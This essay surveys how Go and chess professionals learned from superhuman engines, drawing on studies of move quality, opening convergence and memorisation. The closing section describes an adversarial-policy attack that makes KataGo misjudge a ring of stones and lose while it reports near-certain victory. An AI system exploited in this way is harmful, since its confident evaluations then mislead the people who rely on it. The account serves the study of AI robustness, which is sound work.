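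As in freestyle chess, nobody seems to have measured what the person adds by matching a strong player with engines against the same engine playing alone, on equal hardware and with equal time. Edwards says of people who think they could draw with correspondence players by running Stockfish on a laptop, "let them prove it." A contributor to *ELO rating* suggested trying this by entering an ICCF tournament and giving Stockfish three minutes a move, but didn't know anyone who could be bothered to do it. The rule that players decide their own moves might also prevent such a test.

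If the laptop drew every game, that would show that a person isn't needed to avoid losing, but not whether a person can improve on the engine. To test that, the organisers would need openings with an evaluation near +1.00, where White wins about half the games between equal engines, and each side would have to play every opening once with each colour. If the human-engine team won 55 percent of its games with White and lost 45 percent with Black, drawing the rest, its lead would reach two standard deviations after about 400 games. If each person played 16 games at once over two years, the test would need about 25 strong players.

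## How Go professionals took up AI moves

Chess grandmasters had about twenty years to get used to engines as the engines caught up with them, but Go professionals had far less time. The programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto recalls in *Trends and Observations in Computer Go* that the best Go programs played like average amateurs until 2006. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. Within five years, professionals had rebuilt their openings around engine moves, including one that teachers used to forbid.

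### Sixty games without a loss

The most famous move of that match was AlphaGo's 37th in the second game. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind, and he said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

Around the turn of the year, an updated AlphaGo played leading professionals online under the names Magister and Master and won all 60 games. These wins made its earlier strange move harder to dismiss as a curiosity. Gu Li, a former world number one who was among the losers, wrote that AlphaGo had "completely subverted the control and judgment of us Go players", in a post quoted in *Google’s AlphaGo AI Runs the Table on Asia’s Go Champs* (Morris, 2017). Ke Jie, the top-ranked player at the time, also lost. He told his followers that people had worked at the game for thousands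 of years and a computer was now telling them it was all wrong, according to *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (Sun, 2017).

At this stage, Go players who deferred to AlphaGo had only its results and game records to go on, because DeepMind never released the program to them. Professionals who doubted one of its moves couldn't enter their own and see the reply, as chess players could with an engine. They had to work out for themselves why AlphaGo's moves were good.

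### The invasion that teachers forbade

Go players name the points near a corner by their distance from the two edges. The 4-4 point, or star point, is on the fourth line from both edges and is a common place for a first stone in a corner. A stone there is useful for building towards the sides and the centre, but it leaves the corner open, so the opponent can invade at the 3-3 point, one step diagonally closer to the corner.

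An invader who plays correctly ends up with a small group of stones in the corner that the defender can't capture. While the invader secures this group, the defender builds a wall of stones around the outside. Players can count the territory the invader gains, but not the influence the wall gives the defender over the rest of the board.

Teachers thought this was a terrible trade early in the game, when the board is nearly empty and a wall has the most influence. Lin (2017) writes in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* that an early invasion under a lone star-point stone would have "undoubtedly been ridiculed". Players saved the invasion for later, when the defender already had stones along both sides and the usual approaches to the corner no longer worked.

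The textbook sequence ended with four moves that everyone played automatically. The invader pushed a stone out along the edge and the defender blocked it. The invader then protected that stone, and the defender added a stone to repair the weak point in the wall. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) explains that AlphaGo left out these four moves and played elsewhere. The corner is then slightly less secure, but the invader can save it either by escaping along the side or by finishing the old sequence later. If the defender stops one, the invader uses the other.

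The four moves had mostly helped the defender. Resigning in Sente's *The 3-3 Invasion 1* (2021) points out that the corner survives even if the defender attacks it first, so the invader had been reinforcing a group that was already safe. Skipping the four moves leaves the wall's weak point unrepaired and gives the invader a free turn, which can be used to place a stone that limits the wall's influence.

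The teachers were therefore right about the position they had judged. Lin notes that players still consider the wall at the end of the old sequence far better than the corner. Nobody had seriously examined the same invasion without its last four moves, and that had a lot to do with how people learned the game. Yang Rong, a retired professional, told Sun that he and his friends had all tried such moves as children and their teachers had scolded them for it.

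Go players couldn't replace the old rule with an equally simple new one, such as always preferring territory to influence. Baker and Fan show another game in which AlphaGo let its opponent take three corners and relied almost entirely on influence. The value of a wall depended on the whole board, and AlphaGo seemed to evaluate this better than people did.

### Five months from shock to habit

Professionals took up the invasion on very little evidence. Sun writes that AlphaGo played it regularly in the online games, but Michael Redmond, an American professional, counted it in only two of the 60. Lin identifies them as the games against Kim Jiseok and Gu Zihao, where it came at moves 19 and 29. Stronger evidence came in May 2017, when DeepMind released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. In the American Go Association's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (2017), Redmond says those games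 contain about 40 early invasions.

By then the leading players had already developed their own ways of using the move. In March 2017, professionals were trying it in official games, usually by giving the opponent a wall and then restricting it. Li Zhe, a Chinese professional, interpreted the move more aggressively. He argued that the invasion takes away the star-point stone's base, the room along the edge that it needs to be safe, so the wall can come under attack. On 27 April he invaded at move 7 against Li Xuanhao and placed his next stones so that it was hard to tell who was attacking whom.

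Ke Jie then used the invasion in almost every official game for several weeks and had a winning streak. On 16 May he played it as early as move 6. A week later he tried it against AlphaGo, at move 7 of the first game of their match in Wuzhen, China. Xu Ying, a professional commenting on the game, said that no teacher would have allowed it so early. Ke said afterwards that he had copied AlphaGo to see how it would handle its own strategy. He lost the game by half a point, the smallest possible margin.

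These players imitated AlphaGo, but they also did a lot of their own thinking. A person, Li Zhe, supplied the explanation, and Ke's opponents tried several countermeasures before anyone could look up the answer. Lin concludes that a human developed AlphaGo's idea further. He also found that in Ke's game of 16 May, both players missed the right moment for an exchange because the shape was still new to them.

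A columnist for the American Go Association wrote that any strong player would have laughed at the move a year earlier, but that it was now common throughout professional tournaments, sometimes as Black's second stone. By 2021, Resigning in Sente presented it to amateurs as a basic corner opening.

### The blue spot

Once public programs appeared, players no longer had to guess at AlphaGo's reasons, or at least at its preferences. Pascutto released Leela in February 2017. Its successor, Leela Zero, was free and learned by playing itself, as AlphaGo's later versions had done. Facebook AI (2019) offered a Windows version of its own program, ELF OpenGo, as a training aid, along with its analysis of 87,000 professional games going back to the 18th century. KataGo, released in 2019, is now the program that South Korean professionals use most.

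Many players viewed Leela Zero's analysis through Lizzie, a free program that draws a coloured circle on each move the engine searches. In the forum thread *Some Questions about Lizzie/LZ*, a user explains that blue marks the engine's choice, green marks other moves it has searched substantially, and red marks moves it has hardly searched. Each circle shows the estimated win rate with the number of visits below it.

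In November 2018, the forum contributor ez4u (2018) reported in *"Koko ga Ao!" (Here is Blue)* a phrase that his teacher had heard at the headquarters of the Japanese Go association. Professionals going over their games would point to a move and say "koko ga ao" ("here is blue"), using the colour in the analysis program Lizzie to say that the move was right. They had also begun to describe who was ahead as a percentage instead of in points.

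The colour the engine gives a move is a much rougher guide to its quality than it looks. Another contributor to *Some Questions about Lizzie/LZ* warns that the win rate for a move with few visits can be far off, and that moves the engine doesn't favour are often playable. A red circle may only mean that the engine mostly searched other moves. As in chess, a professional can check by entering the move. A player who just remembers the blue spots doesn't learn how much worse the alternatives were.

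*AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, Michelle Kim's February 2026 report for MIT Technology Review (republished in Griffin (2026), *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*), describes how the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, now studies. Every morning he opens KataGo, follows the blue spot that marks its chosen move, and rearranges the stones to work out why the engine chose it. Before a match he spends most of his waking hours on this, and he compares it to an ascetic practice. Mok Jin-seok, the head coach of the South Korean team, says in Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo* that players today must accept AI and make it their own, and that Shin absorbs its moves better than other professionals.

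Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest women in the game, learned Go from her father, who was also a professional. She told Michelle Kim that she needed time to abandon everything she knew. "The intuition I had built up over the years turned out to be wrong," she said. KataGo showed winning chances but didn't explain them, so she tried to develop a new feeling for good moves from the blue spots marking its suggestions. Professionals' choice of openings can't show whether they came to understand these moves or only learned to reproduce them.

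### What 15 million moves show

In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured how openings changed across professional Go. They collected 69,996 games from 2003 to 2021, with about 15 million moves by 1,714 players. They looked at joseki, standard patterns of play in a corner that are supposed to leave both sides equally well off. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where the players fought, because play in later corners depends too much on the stones already on the board.

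The most popular old patterns quickly went out of use. Four of the five leading patterns of the AI period had hardly ever occurred before, and the most common one rose from almost 0 to 18.7 percent of all patterns soon after February 2017. Choi and colleagues show the leading patterns as board diagrams and don't name the 3-3 invasion in their text. The invasion fits the description of a pattern that suddenly became common after hardly ever being played, but the 18.7 percent may not be its share.

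Players also came to use far fewer patterns. From 2003 until the arrival of public programs, the four most common patterns together made up 8 to 13 percent of the total. Their share then tripled, to as much as 37 percent. The researchers also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It adds up the squares of all the shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

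The index rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05. If all patterns were equally common, those values would correspond to 200 and 20 patterns in use. A pattern with a share of 18.7 percent contributes 0.035 on its own, so much of the rise may come from one very popular pattern.

The strongest players changed their play the most. Choi and colleagues compared the top tenth of professionals in each year's ranking with the bottom tenth. Between 2003 and 2021, the ten leading patterns rose from about 4 to 66.8 percent of those the top group played, and from about 2.5 to 52.6 percent of those the bottom group played. The researchers think stronger players are better at working out the reasons behind moves that an engine doesn't explain, and add that top players had nobody else to learn from. But the figures would look much the same if top players had prepared harder because their opponents did, which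 is how engines spread through chess openings.

The study has no comparison group of professionals who went without AI, so it relies on timing, which is persuasive because the shares had been stable for 14 years and then changed sharply. It is less clear which AI caused the change. Choi and colleagues start the AI period with the release of Leela, but Li Zhe, Ke and others were copying AlphaGo's moves from game records that spring. Yearly figures can't separate the effect of those records from the effect of having an engine at home.

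The researchers also call the new patterns superior because they are better balanced, meaning that neither side's winning chances change much from move to move. But an engine estimates those chances, so patterns learned from engines were bound to do well. The engines' wins are better evidence that the patterns are good.

Although the first eight moves have converged, whole games haven't necessarily become alike. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, which they can't prepare at home. Players told Michelle Kim that the decisive part of the game has moved to the middle, where there are too many possibilities to memorise. But Ke said in 2021 that the same opening moves, repeated again and again, were "very tiring and painful to watch", and that he felt exactly as the fans did.

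### How often professionals match the engine

In 2022 a study by the Korean Baduk League (baduk is Korean for Go) found that Shin's moves matched AI's 37.5 percent of the time, against an average of 28.5 percent for all players. Professional games in Choi and colleagues' data last about 215 moves, or 107 per player, so Shin would match AI on about 40 moves a game and the average player on about 30. That difference could be luck in one game, but it is much too large to be luck over a season.

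As in chess, forced replies count as matches, which raises everyone's match rate and hides much of the difference between players. If 20 moves in every 100 are so obvious that everyone finds them, Shin matches the engine on 17.5 of the other 80, while the average player matches it on 8.5. Shin therefore agrees with the engine about twice as often where there is a real choice.

The match rate also excludes the engine's second choice, even if it is almost as good as the first. The investigators in the Metta case counted such moves, so Metta's usual 70 to 80 percent can't be compared with Shin's 37.5 percent.

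Michelle Kim also reports that, according to many players, the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to what AI suggests. This can't be true of typical games if it means the engine's first choice every time. A player makes 25 of those 50 moves, and the average professional matches the engine's first choice about 30 times per game, which would leave only five or six matches for the player's remaining 82 moves. That is very unlikely, since many of those moves are forced replies. The players may mean that their moves are among those the engine recommends, or they may be describing the most heavily prepared games.

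Stronger players should agree with a strong engine more often even if they have never used one. To find out how much of Shin's 37.5 percent comes from training with AI, the league would need to compare it with his rate before 2017 or with the rate of an equally strong player who had trained without AI, though such a player would be hard to find now.

Shin is nicknamed "Shintelligence" because his play resembles AI's. When a Chinese professional beat him in December 2022 with play that also looked like an engine's, another professional, Yang Dingxin, raised suspicions of cheating, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Did the Chinese Player Who Defeated Shin Jinseo Use 'AI Tricks'?* As in the Metta case, training with engines could explain the resemblance.

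### Who can train with the best

Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University in South Korea, told Michelle Kim that before engines were public, training meant studying under top male players, and that women had trouble getting into the circles where the most competitive games took place. Any player can now use a home computer to play against an engine stronger than any of those men.

Some women have since done better than any before them. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin. In 2024 Kim Chae-young, the only woman taking part, won the postseason playoffs of the Korean league. She says AI helped her confidence as well as her moves. The top men had seemed invincible to her until she analysed their games with an engine and saw how many mistakes they made.

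These are individual successes, and neither shows that AI has narrowed the general gap between men and women. In *Article*, Matovic (2026) shared a link to Michelle Kim's report with a computer-chess forum, where Uri Blass asked why engines hadn't reduced the gap in chess. One reply suggested that Go had been less open to women because the best pupils used to live in their master's house. If so, engines would help women more in Go, where they had a larger barrier to get around. But Nordic Go Dojo's *Impact of Go AI on the Professional Go World* says that the system of live-in pupils was already fading in the 2000s, and suggests smaller families and stricter child welfare laws among the causes. Go may therefore have become somewhat more open to women before the engines arrived.

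Players far from the main Go countries could also benefit. Fan Hui, a three-time European champion, was one of the first people to practise regularly against AlphaGo, and Sun reports that his world ranking rose from the 600s to the 300s in a few months. Later, anyone with a good enough computer could practise in a similar way against Leela and its successors.

Players with equal access to AI don't necessarily benefit equally from it. Michelle Kim writes that AI has narrowed the gap between players by helping everyone perfect the opening, while Choi and colleagues found that the strongest professionals took up the new patterns most. Both could be true, because weaker players may gain more from each new pattern they learn. Blass pointed out that top players probably remember more opening moves from the same hours of study, which would preserve some of their advantage.

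### Lee Sedol's objection

Lee Sedol retired in 2019, three years after his match with AlphaGo. He told Michelle Kim that he had learned Go as an art, and that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art." In The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, he calls Go after AlphaGo a game with a predetermined answer and asks what purpose professionals serve in it. He says he used to inspire fans by finding new techniques, and that he no longer has that reason to play.

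Lee is partly describing what professionals do, and the pattern study largely supports him for the opening. But professionals also copied before AI. They memorised joseki from books and teachers, and played the last four moves of the 3-3 invasion without thinking about them. They had many more sequences to copy, though, and people had worked out all of them. A player who discovered a new one could add it to the shared stock, as Lee did.

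"Predetermined answer" is too strong, since an engine's evaluation is usually an unproved estimate. The distinction may matter little to professionals, who can rarely show that the estimate is wrong and lose games when they ignore it.

Lee's other claim is about what makes a professional's life worthwhile. In its response, Nordic Go Dojo argues that he assumes, without saying so, that professionals exist to reach the highest possible level of Go, which no person can now do. Someone who plays to compete with other people, or to entertain them, loses much less. Park Jeong-sang, a South Korean commentator, says that fans don't much enjoy games between AI programs, which are too complex to follow and have too few mistakes. Shin told Michelle Kim that he can still play Go that tells a story only a human can.

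Lee doesn't reject everything AI brought to the game. In *8 years later*, a piece for Google, Lee (2024) wrote that players around the world had used AlphaGo to look for new strategies and ideas. He told Michelle Kim that every Go player dreams of a masterpiece, a close game without mistakes between equal opponents, and that AI might help people play one.

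## Whether players understand the moves they copy

Go professionals who copy engine moves may also learn from them. If so, they should play better even in positions where they have no engine move to remember. Several teams have scored large collections of professional games, but people disagree about whether the scores support learning or memorisation alone.

### Scoring professional moves

The largest study goes back to 1950. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played by 2021. KataGo picked its own move in each position, and the researchers compared it with the player's:

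decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

A player who chooses KataGo's move scores 100. If KataGo gives its own move a 52 percent chance of winning and the player's move 49 percent, the player scores 97. After adjusting for who was playing, the researchers found that decision quality hardly changed between 1950 and 2016 and then rose sharply. They scored only the first 60 moves of each game, a choice that later became central to the dispute.

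Shin and colleagues think that players improved partly by breaking with tradition. In each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game, and subtracted its number from 60 to get a novelty score. A game whose first new sequence comes at move 10 scores 50. New sequences should come later as the collection of past games grows, but they suddenly came earlier after the superhuman engines arrived.

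By these figures, novelty played a smaller role in the improvement than the paper's title suggests. Before AI, a game's first new move was on average 0.61 points worse than its other moves. Afterwards the other moves improved by 0.60 points and the new ones by 1.11, which nearly closed the gap. But a game has only one such move among its first 60. If each of the other 59 improved by 0.60 points, they account for about 97 percent of the total gain. A new move might also lead to positions that players handle better, which this comparison doesn't measure. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

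In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, accepted by the Strategic Management Journal, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found a similar rise over a shorter period. They used Leela Zero to score 749,190 moves, the first 30 from each of 24,973 games played between 2015 and 2019. Before Leela's release in February 2017, a professional's move lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of winning chance compared with the engine's choice. Afterwards, the average loss was 0.756 points smaller, a drop of about 31 percent. Players matched the engine's first choice more often, and mistakes that lost ten points or more became about a third less common.

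There are good reasons to credit the engines for this improvement. Professionals did not improve after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a Go program much weaker than they were, so having a computer to practise against was apparently not enough. After a superhuman engine was released, they improved more in China and South Korea than in Japan, where AlphaGo had attracted much less interest. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points a move more than older players, although the two groups had shown no such difference before that release. Choi and colleagues suggest that younger players trust algorithms more readily and are more used to new technology.

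Both teams used an engine to score the moves of players who study with engines, so copying raises the score whether or not the player understands the moves. Game results provide a check that doesn't depend on the engine. Younger players won 53.1 percent of their games against older ones before the release and 58.5 percent afterwards. But Choi and colleagues estimated that better opening moves accounted for only about a fifth of the younger players' extra success. The rest may have come from better play later in the game, or from causes unrelated to AI, such as the older group getting older.

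### The case for memorisation

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had simply memorised engine moves. When they removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 percent of the total, they found that the remaining moves had also improved. Decision quality had also risen for moves 21 to 50. Players could hardly have memorised the right answers to those whole positions, because by move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before.

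A player reciting a memorised sequence should have nothing left to recite once the opponent departs from it. The researchers therefore examined the moves players made right after an opponent had deviated from KataGo's choices, and found that these too were better than before AI. They also added 600,000 engine moves to the collection, dated just before the superhuman programs appeared, so that players would no longer get credit for copying an engine's new idea. New sequences still appeared earlier in the game than they used to.

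Vazquez Nuñez, a competitive Go player, finds none of this convincing. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* reinterprets the published results without new calculations, and argues that the tests treat Go as if people memorised it the way they memorise chess. Chess players memorise openings as positions of the whole board, whereas Go players memorise joseki, which are sequences of moves in a single corner. Early in the game the corners hardly affect one another, so a whole-board position can be new even though every part of it is familiar. In one of the essay's examples, a practice game reached a position at move 7 that was not in an online database of 80,000 games, but up to move 36 both players had made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

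Players who knew only 20 corner patterns could produce new whole-board sequences for years by reciting them. Playing one pattern in each corner would give 20 × 20 × 20 × 20, or 160,000, combinations, even before counting the different orders of play. This weakens the test on moves 21 to 50, and also the one with the added engine moves, which covers only a small part of the possible combinations.

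Removing the moves that match KataGo's first choice still leaves memorised moves in the sample. According to Vazquez Nuñez, a typical opening position has more than ten moves that engines and people consider almost equally good, and experts know most of them. Suppose a professional used to play a traditional move that lowered their chance of winning by 4 percentage points, and now plays the engine's third choice, which lowers it by 0.3. The new move doesn't match the engine's first choice, so it stays in the sample, and the measured quality of their play has risen by 3.7 points through memory alone. A player's reply may also be memorised when the opponent deviates by playing the engine's second choice, since a well-prepared player has probably studied that position.

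These objections, from someone who knows how players prepare, show that the tests cannot rule out memorised corner patterns, but they don't show that players learned nothing else. To argue that they learned nothing else, Vazquez Nuñez says that players improved only up to about move 60, after which the local fights merge and memory no longer helps. In a typical tournament game, Vazquez Nuñez makes no more than five to ten real decisions before move 60, and they matter less than the later ones. If professionals understood the engine's opening moves, they should have carried some of that understanding into the middle of the game.

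### Where the improvement stops

The figure of 60 comes from a misunderstanding about how to count moves. The 2023 study stops at move 60 of the game, and cites *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) as its reason. That earlier study covers 1.3 million moves by South Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020, and numbers each player's own moves separately. It found that players improved in their first 50 moves, which takes the game to about move 100, but found no improvement from their 51st to their 140th. The critique uses the same cutoff as the 2023 study.

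According to Vazquez Nuñez, players cannot rely on memorised patterns after about move 60, so an improvement between moves 60 and 100 would be hard to explain by memory. The evidence for such an improvement is thin, because it comes from one country and the larger 2023 study reports gains only up to move 50. The first study found no gain later in the game, and the 2023 study did not cover that part.

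Choi and colleagues covered later moves only by extending their sample to include more of each game. Over the first 30 moves, younger players improved by 0.203 points a move more than older players. Over the first 180 moves, the difference was 0.050. These averages imply a difference of roughly 0.02 points a move between moves 31 and 180, about a tenth of the difference over the first 30. The comparison could miss an improvement that both groups shared, but it suggests that any gains younger players made from their engines came mostly in the first 30 moves.

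Measuring move quality by win rate makes improvement in later moves harder to see. On an empty board, Vazquez Nuñez's computer gives White a 60 percent chance of winning with 7.5 points of compensation for moving second, and 44 percent with 6.5. One point therefore changes the chance of winning by 16 percentage points at the start, but hardly at all in a lopsided game. Vazquez Nuñez concludes that the measure exaggerates early mistakes, but considers it fair for comparing moves at the same stage of different games.

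Even that comparison may be unfair. If professionals now play the opening better, they probably reach the middle game in closer positions than they used to, and in close positions a mistake of the same size lowers the chance of winning more. Suppose a typical middle-game mistake used to lose 2 points and now loses 1.5, but each lost point now lowers the chance of winning by a third more than it did before. The measured quality would stay the same even though the players had improved. KataGo's point estimates would avoid most of this problem, and a study that used them for whole games could do more to settle the dispute than another test on the first 60 moves.

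### Why the opening may be easier to learn

Players may also improve mainly in the opening because that is where they can learn the most from an engine. Corner positions recur often, so a professional who studies one will soon have a chance to use what he learned. Middle-game positions hardly ever repeat, so a player might understand an engine's move in one and never reach a position similar enough to benefit.

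Choi and colleagues offer a different reason, which is that players face the most uncertainty in the opening and can therefore learn the most there. The 2021 study doesn't fit this explanation very well. Professionals had the most room to improve between their own 31st and 60th moves, well after the opening, because those moves fell furthest short of the engine's. They did improve in the first part of that stretch, up to their 50th move. Shin and colleagues suggest that later positions may have been too complex and too different from one game to the next to learn from, so players concentrated on earlier moves.

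A comparison of South Korean Go professionals who were doing military service with those who were not hints that players learn more from using an engine than from studying its game records. South Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months, during which professionals can play at most about one tournament game a month and have little access to a powerful computer. Neither group improved noticeably while only AlphaGo's game records were available. After Leela Zero appeared in October 2017, the players with access to it began to play better, while the soldiers stayed at about the same level.

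The researchers conclude that players learned from seeing the AI's reasoning, after learning little from its moves alone. Leela Zero shows candidate moves, a win rate for each and the continuation it expects. This is less than reasoning, but players can use it to work out reasons. If they enter what looks like an obvious refutation of a suggested move, they can see the engine's answer and find the stone that makes it work. They can check for that stone the next time they consider the move, so players who do this regularly learn when a move works as well as what it is.

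The soldiers are an imperfect comparison, since they lost their practice games and most of their study time as well as access to the engine. Leela Zero also gave everyone else an unlimited supply of positions to memorise. The results support the claim that access to an engine helped, but they don't distinguish players who questioned it from players who copied it.

Engines may also have discouraged one way players used to find the reasons behind moves. Shin Jin-seo told an interviewer in 2021 that professionals used to replay their games together and discuss which move had been the mistake. He said those discussions have become almost meaningless now that an engine shows how much each move hurts a player's position, but he still considered training with AI a limitless help.

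Much of the improvement in the first 50 moves probably comes from memorised patterns, because players have every incentive to memorise them and none of the tests rules this out. But players may also understand the patterns they memorise, and a move's score can't show whether they do. Vazquez Nuñez knows players who have clearly learned from AI, and says the open question is what separates them from the rest.

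### Chess players had less to catch up on

Elite chess players had engines stronger than themselves for more than a decade before neural-network engines arrived. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, used Stockfish 16 to judge more than 11.6 million moves from the games of the world's top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 seniors in each year from 1985 to 2021. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which at this level are mostly well-known theory, and everything after move 60.

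The top 20 players improved gradually, mostly between the mid-1990s and the early 2010s. The juniors improved suddenly around 1999, when strong programs and the internet had become widely available. Neither group showed another jump after AlphaZero and its successors, though the researchers had expected one. Both groups played somewhat worse in 2020 and 2021, possibly because of faster games and the pandemic.

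Bilalić and colleagues think Go professionals had more to learn than chess players, who already had superhuman engines to learn from. By their figures, the best chess engines were rated around 3050 before the new engines arrived, compared with 2850 for the best people. In Go, the best program before AlphaGo was rated about 2000, too weak to be useful to professionals, the best of whom were rated almost 4000. The new Go engines then passed 5000.

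The study covers only a short time after that exchange. Leela Chess Zero became available in 2018, and Stockfish did not use a neural network until September 2020. Accuracy is also a poor measure of some of what players say they learned. Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero and began to sacrifice material more often for long-term activity. From July 2018 to October 2020 he went 125 games without a loss, but his accuracy never quite returned to its 2012 and 2013 level. Complicated positions lower accuracy, so he may have learned something that the score doesn't measure.

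Ordinary tournament players may have gained more. In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) examined 3.9 million slow games from 2015 to 2023 in which both players were rated at least 1500. About 24 percent were draws before the pandemic and about 28 percent afterwards. The rise was about the same among games between the same two people with the same colours. Stronger players draw more often, and after the pandemic players drew as often as higher-rated players had before it. Players rated 2000 drew about as often as those rated 2144 had, and players rated 1700 about as often as those rated 1906 had.

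Ratings hardly changed, because they measure players only against one another and don't rise if everyone improves by the same amount. Ben-Moshe and Genesove take the extra draws as a sign of such shared improvement, with the new Stockfish as the likely cause. Go has almost no draws, so shared improvement could not show up this way in its results.

This doesn't contradict the findings on the top 20, since the estimated gains were larger at lower ratings. But the study had no data on the moves or on who used an engine, and the pandemic changed chess in other ways during the same months. Even if engines caused the gains, the gains may not reflect understanding, because a player can get more draws by memorising safer openings. Testing whether players understand an engine's idea requires giving them a position they haven't seen.

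### Testing four grandmasters on AlphaZero's ideas

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* tested whether four grandmasters could apply AlphaZero's ideas to new chess positions. The researchers searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that it used in its own games but that were missing from human ones. They kept those that another network could learn from examples, and picked positions that illustrated each idea. The grandmasters, one rated between 2600 and 2700 and three between 2700 and 2800, first solved one set of positions without help. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for that set, and finally solved new positions based on the same ideas.

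The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After, on new positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If all the positions were equally hard, luck would produce a gain that large about one time in fifty. The researchers acknowledge that difficulty may have varied. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one position.

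The study also had no comparison group that solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines. This matters because the grandmasters may have learned something simpler than AlphaZero's ideas. After a dozen surprising solutions, a strong player might guess that the natural move is usually wrong and look for a stranger one. That would raise the player's score without any understanding of why AlphaZero preferred the move.

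The grandmasters' comments are better evidence that they learned something. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop a little further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. After seeing the line, the grandmaster explained that the pawn move ruled out a good plan for Black and gave White a target for an attack. He had solved none of the four positions for this idea in the first test, and solved two of four afterwards.

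A grandmaster did not retain another idea, which was to play for space and active pieces while behind in material. He found AlphaZero's move in one of the first positions, though he missed some of the finer points, and then failed on a later one. He had considered the right pawn move there but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that seemed to hold on to the extra material. In AlphaZero's line, the rook turned out to be badly placed.

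In the second test, several grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, and the scoring counted these answers as wrong. The researchers suspect the players had learned the idea but fell back on more familiar ones when they had to decide. If so, the scores understate what the players had learned, though perhaps not what they could use in a game.

The experiment is small, but it tests understanding more directly than the Go studies because the grandmasters had to apply an idea in a position they had not studied. The results suggest that very strong players can learn some of an engine's ideas from a few examples but often fail to.

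### Students who felt in control

People can also be wrong about how much they have learned. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* describes an amateur who reached the highest rank on a Go server, with results as good as those of active professionals. He gave AI all the credit for his improvement and explained in detail how he studied with it. When Vazquez Nuñez looked through the amateur's games, it seemed clear that the amateur was using an engine in every one.

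Vazquez Nuñez, who began teaching at an online Go school in 2020, had seen similar behaviour there. The school had a practice league with no ratings or prizes, and its teachers reviewed the games. The teachers did not expect anyone to cheat, but some students began to hand in games better than anything they could play themselves. In a few games, both players chose the engine's top moves throughout.

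Vazquez Nuñez, a teacher, estimates that about half the students used AI in at least one game and that one in ten did so habitually. The estimate is based on reading the games and on private confessions and interviews, and nobody else has checked it. The dispute over Carlo Metta's games showed how hard it is to recognise engine use from the moves alone.

Many of the students said they already had an engine running on a second screen and looked at it when they got stuck. Others said they used one because they were afraid of seeming incompetent in front of the school. Vazquez Nuñez was surprised that they all said they had still been in control. They felt they were thinking for themselves and improving, and they saw the engine as a tool for bringing out ability they already had.

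Professionals find out how much they have learned when they play in tournaments without an engine, but these students had avoided that test. Vazquez Nuñez thinks that people who only use engines to review their games can fool themselves in much the same way, and treats the school as a small example of people giving up control to AI without noticing. Some of the students had made a rule to play only moves that lost fewer than a certain number of points according to the computer, so they chose every move themselves, but only from those the engine had approved.

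## Positions that superhuman engines misjudge

Stockfish and KataGo badly misjudge certain types of position, including some that a beginner could handle. Students who play only moves that an engine rates as good also copy its mistakes. Such mistakes are rare, and a person who tries to correct either engine in an ordinary game will usually be wrong.

### A ring of stones

In Go, connected stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty. The best-known position that KataGo misjudges has a large group that forms a closed ring. A small enemy group sits inside the ring, and more enemy stones gradually close in from outside.

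*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes a typical game. White opened so badly that KataGo, playing Black, put its winning chances above 90 percent before move 10. At move 20 White started a small group in one quarter of the board that seemed unable to survive, and Black surrounded it with a ring of stones. At move 74 White began to surround the ring, which took more than a hundred moves. Until White played move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin, but KataGo played elsewhere and lost all of it.

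In games like this, KataGo usually reports a winning chance above 99 percent, often until one move before the capture. A person can see the danger by counting the ring's remaining liberties. The easiest defence is to capture the small group inside before the opponent captures the ring. The team's Go expert thought someone with only a few months' experience might find the saving moves.

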